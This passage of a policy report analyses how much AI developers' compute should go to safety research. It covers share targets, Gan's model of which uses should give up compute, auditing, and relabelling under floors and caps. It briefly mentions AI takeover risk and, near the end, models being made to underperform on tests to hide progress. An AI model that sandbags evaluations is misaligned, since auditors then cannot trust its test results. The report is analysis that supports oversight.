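A newer proposal ties the target to what models can do. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) called for 25 percent of compute to go to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs.

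The 205 comes from comparing two disasters. Chernobyl caused about $700 billion in damage. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, cost about $3 billion to $6 billion. At the time, the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumed that danger doubles with every 5 points, so a model that scores 205 would be about 147 times as dangerous, which would raise $5 billion in damage to roughly Chernobyl's level. ptd calls this assumption heavily simplified. ptd also calls the 25 percent obviously too low, but thinks companies might accept that share and that it would set a precedent.

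The nuclear comparison has another weakness. A regulator decides what a plant must withstand, engineers design the containment and backup cooling, and the cost of those systems determines the safety share. Nobody has an equivalent design for a safe AI system, so 25 percent could be far too little or more than a developer can usefully spend.

The AI Futures Project also suggested using 25 percent of compute for safety and at least 70 percent for serving customers. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, so safety would get at least 83 percent of R&D compute (25 of every 30 units). By contrast, if a company uses half its compute for R&D, a third of its R&D compute is only about 17 percent of its total compute.

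Larsen and Dean would instead cap capability research. They estimate that limiting it to 15 percent of compute, starting in January 2027, would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

### Gan's model of where safety compute comes from

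None of these targets comes from an estimate of how much risk a given share removes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks a related question: if a company is to do more safety research, who should give up the compute? In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

The starting split of compute is 50, 5 and 45 percent, with 5 percent going to safety. That 5 percent is about 9 percent of R&D compute, more than the 6 percent Anthropic reported.

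The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. This takes 18 months at the starting split, with the company's compute doubling every six months. Capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share slows progress by about 29 percent and lengthens the period by about four months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that lowers the danger of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At each moment,

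danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−*S*)

Every 0.69 added to *S* halves all later danger. The speed at which *S* grows, compared with its speed at the starting split, is

½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 0.05)

A company learns the first half without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by 62 percent.

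Customers lose the same total amount of service under each of the last three plans in the table, about two months of what they would normally get during the period.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up compute early on | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
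| Capability research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the service they get. Taking it from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models, but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. At the second plan's split, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore reduces danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

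Whether customers or capability research is the better source, measured by danger removed per unit of service lost, depends on how much customers gain when development finishes. Capability research then stops and its chips become free. If customers can use all of those chips, their share rises to 95 percent, so delay loses them a lot of service and customers are the better source. If they can't use more than the original 45 percent, delay loses them much less and capability research is the better source. The last row of the table assumes this second case. The two sources are equal if customers' share is 63.5 percent after development ends.

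The answer also depends on the starting split. If capability research begins with more than 64 percent of compute, cutting it causes so little delay that it is the better place to take compute from in either case. Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts suggest this is true of Anthropic, though they don't list research compute separately.

The chances of catastrophe in the model are assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent starting chance from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance to 40 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent instead, a plan that takes compute from customers mostly early on lowers it to 14 percent, and the break-even point stays the same. Gan also assumed that safety compute improves safety, so the model's results can't be evidence for that.

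In the model, the early plan works better than the constant one because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. Yet an auditor who checked near the end would find a safety share of 5 percent under the early plan and 14.8 percent under the constant one. The advantage of starting early could disappear if safety research became several times more productive as models improved. The AI Futures Project expects more capable AI systems to help with alignment, so it considers extra time most valuable late in the process.

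### When safety work also advances capability

Gan also tries a version in which each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research, so more safety research slightly speeds up development. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, taken from customers, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without this side effect.

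The side effect matters more for how much compute a regulator can move to safety. Customers get better models sooner, so they lose less service overall, and a regulator who knew this could move more of their compute and bring the chance down to about 53 percent. In Gan's tests, a regulator who had to fix the split in advance lost much more from not knowing about the side effect than from not knowing how productive safety research was. An auditor who verifies a safety share should therefore also report how much of the work is likely to improve capabilities.

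### Spending is not effectiveness

Gan's results show that the safety share alone indicates little about risk. The table compares safety shares of 5 and 14.5 percent at different levels of research productivity, with all other risk factors held constant.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at 5% | Chance of catastrophe at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the standard assumption | 97.9% | 96.8% |
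| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Standard assumption | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

An auditor would report the same safety share, 14.5 percent, for every figure in the last column. A developer with unusually productive researchers is safer with a 5 percent share than an average developer with a 14.5 percent share. If a company learned nothing from its safety research, moving compute from capability research to safety research would raise the risk in this model, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability.

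This is a good reason not to rank developers by their safety shares. But direct measures of safety have large gaps too. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. Until that changes, outsiders will have to judge developers on incomplete evidence, including how much each spends on safety. A very low share is more informative than a high one, because a company that does almost no safety research is unlikely to make many breakthroughs, but spending more doesn't guarantee any.

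### Efficient safety work looks small

If the invented developer finds a way to build its safeguard classifiers with 1 unit instead of 4, and gives the other 3 units to capability research, its safety share falls from 12 to 9 percent even though the classifiers work as well as before. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company choosing a training method that is safer but needs ten times as much compute. The extra compute would probably count as capability research, so the safer choice would lower the company's safety share.

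A developer that has really become more efficient at safety work can say so and publish the method. It could also put the freed resources into another safety problem, since none of the nine areas that Bengio and colleagues list is close to solved. If it moves those resources to capability research instead, the fall in its safety share correctly reflects its priorities, even though its models are no less safe for now.

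A constant share can also hide growing effort. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent share gives safety research twice as much compute every six months. Gan normally assumes that only the share affects how fast researchers learn. In a version where the amount matters too, the chance of catastrophe at the starting split is 59 percent instead of 75 percent. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and this is another reason to publish the amount as well as the share.

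### Targets invite low-value spending

A developer that had to raise its safety share from 6 to 25 percent within a year would struggle to find enough good projects and people, but it could easily meet the target by running the same safety tests on many more chips. An auditor would correctly count those tests as safety work, so verification would not prevent this.

The low starting minimum that the AI Futures Project suggests would help, because it would rise only if the research proved useful. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety organisations, so a company short of research ideas could supply researchers who have ideas but too little compute. The proposal also requires companies to publish their results, which would let other researchers see whether a company had just repeated old tests.

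Regulators could also require companies to report the share without setting a target. This would weaken the incentive to waste compute, though a company that wanted to impress recruits would still have some reason to waste it.

### Broken promises and changes over time

These objections matter little when the question is whether a company kept its word. If a developer promises 20 percent and an auditor finds 4 percent under the promised definition, the developer broke its promise, however good its research was. An agreed definition and regular audited disclosures could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's pledge. Larsen and Dean argue that verification would also let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down, and could start a "race to the top".

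Comparing a developer with its own past avoids many of the problems of comparing it with competitors, as long as the definition stays the same. If its safety share falls from 12 to 4 percent over two years while its models become much more capable, it may have found methods that need fewer resources, started a huge training run, or done most of its safety work early, as in Gan's better plan. It may also have lost interest in safety. Outsiders can't tell from the figure which explanation is right, but they can ask the company and check its answer against the absolute amount of safety compute and the published research.

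### Floors, caps and relabelling

If a rule sets a minimum for safety work, a company gains by labelling its other work as safety. A cap on capability research instead rewards a company for labelling that research as anything else, such as safety, product design or customer service.

A company might split 100 units of compute into 60 for capability research, 5 for mixed-purpose work, 5 for safety and 30 for customers. If at least 25 percent must go to safety, it needs 20 more units of safety work. It could get them by relabeling all 5 mixed-purpose units and 15 units of capability research, and change nothing else. If capability research is instead capped at 15 percent, and mixed-purpose work counts toward the cap, the company has to cut or disguise 50 units.

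| | 25% floor for safety | 15% cap on capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Label that helps the company | Safety | Anything except capability research |
| Work an auditor must check | The 25 units reported as safety | The 85 units reported as something else |
| Honest way to comply that may disappoint supporters | Take 20 units from customers and leave capability research alone | Give 50 units to customers and add no safety research |

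Auditors therefore have much more to check under the cap, including compute that appears to serve customers. For example, another firm could pay to use a developer's model, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would close this loophole by making companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

A cap on capability research is easier to check from outside than a floor on safety work, because a cap should slow the growth of capabilities. If a company reports that it has cut capability research by three quarters and its models keep improving as fast as before, auditors have reason to look for hidden or mislabelled work. This check isn't conclusive, because the company may have had a good idea, or it could make its models underperform on tests to hide their progress. A floor has no similar check, since nobody can measure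 whether safety knowledge is growing as fast as it should.

Using both the floor and the cap would combine their strengths, but it would also give companies more reason to pass off capability research as safety, because the false label would help them meet the floor and stay under the cap. Regulators could remove this double benefit for mixed-purpose work by counting such work against the cap and not towards the floor.

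Useful safety research could then use up much of the cap. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of compute it allots to safety would advance capabilities as much as 5 percent spent on capability research, the same one-fifth rate as in Gan's model. If a regulator counted any work with a capability benefit in full, that 25 percent alone would exceed a 15 percent cap. Counting it as only 5 percent, a form of partial credit, would avoid this, but someone would have to estimate the rate for each project.

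According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei would rather not limit compute. He prefers to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would like a longer one.

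In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A waiting period doesn't require auditors to classify all of a company's compute. But they would still have to decide whether the new model was helping with capability research, and if the rule exempted safety work, a company could gain by calling the model's work safety research.
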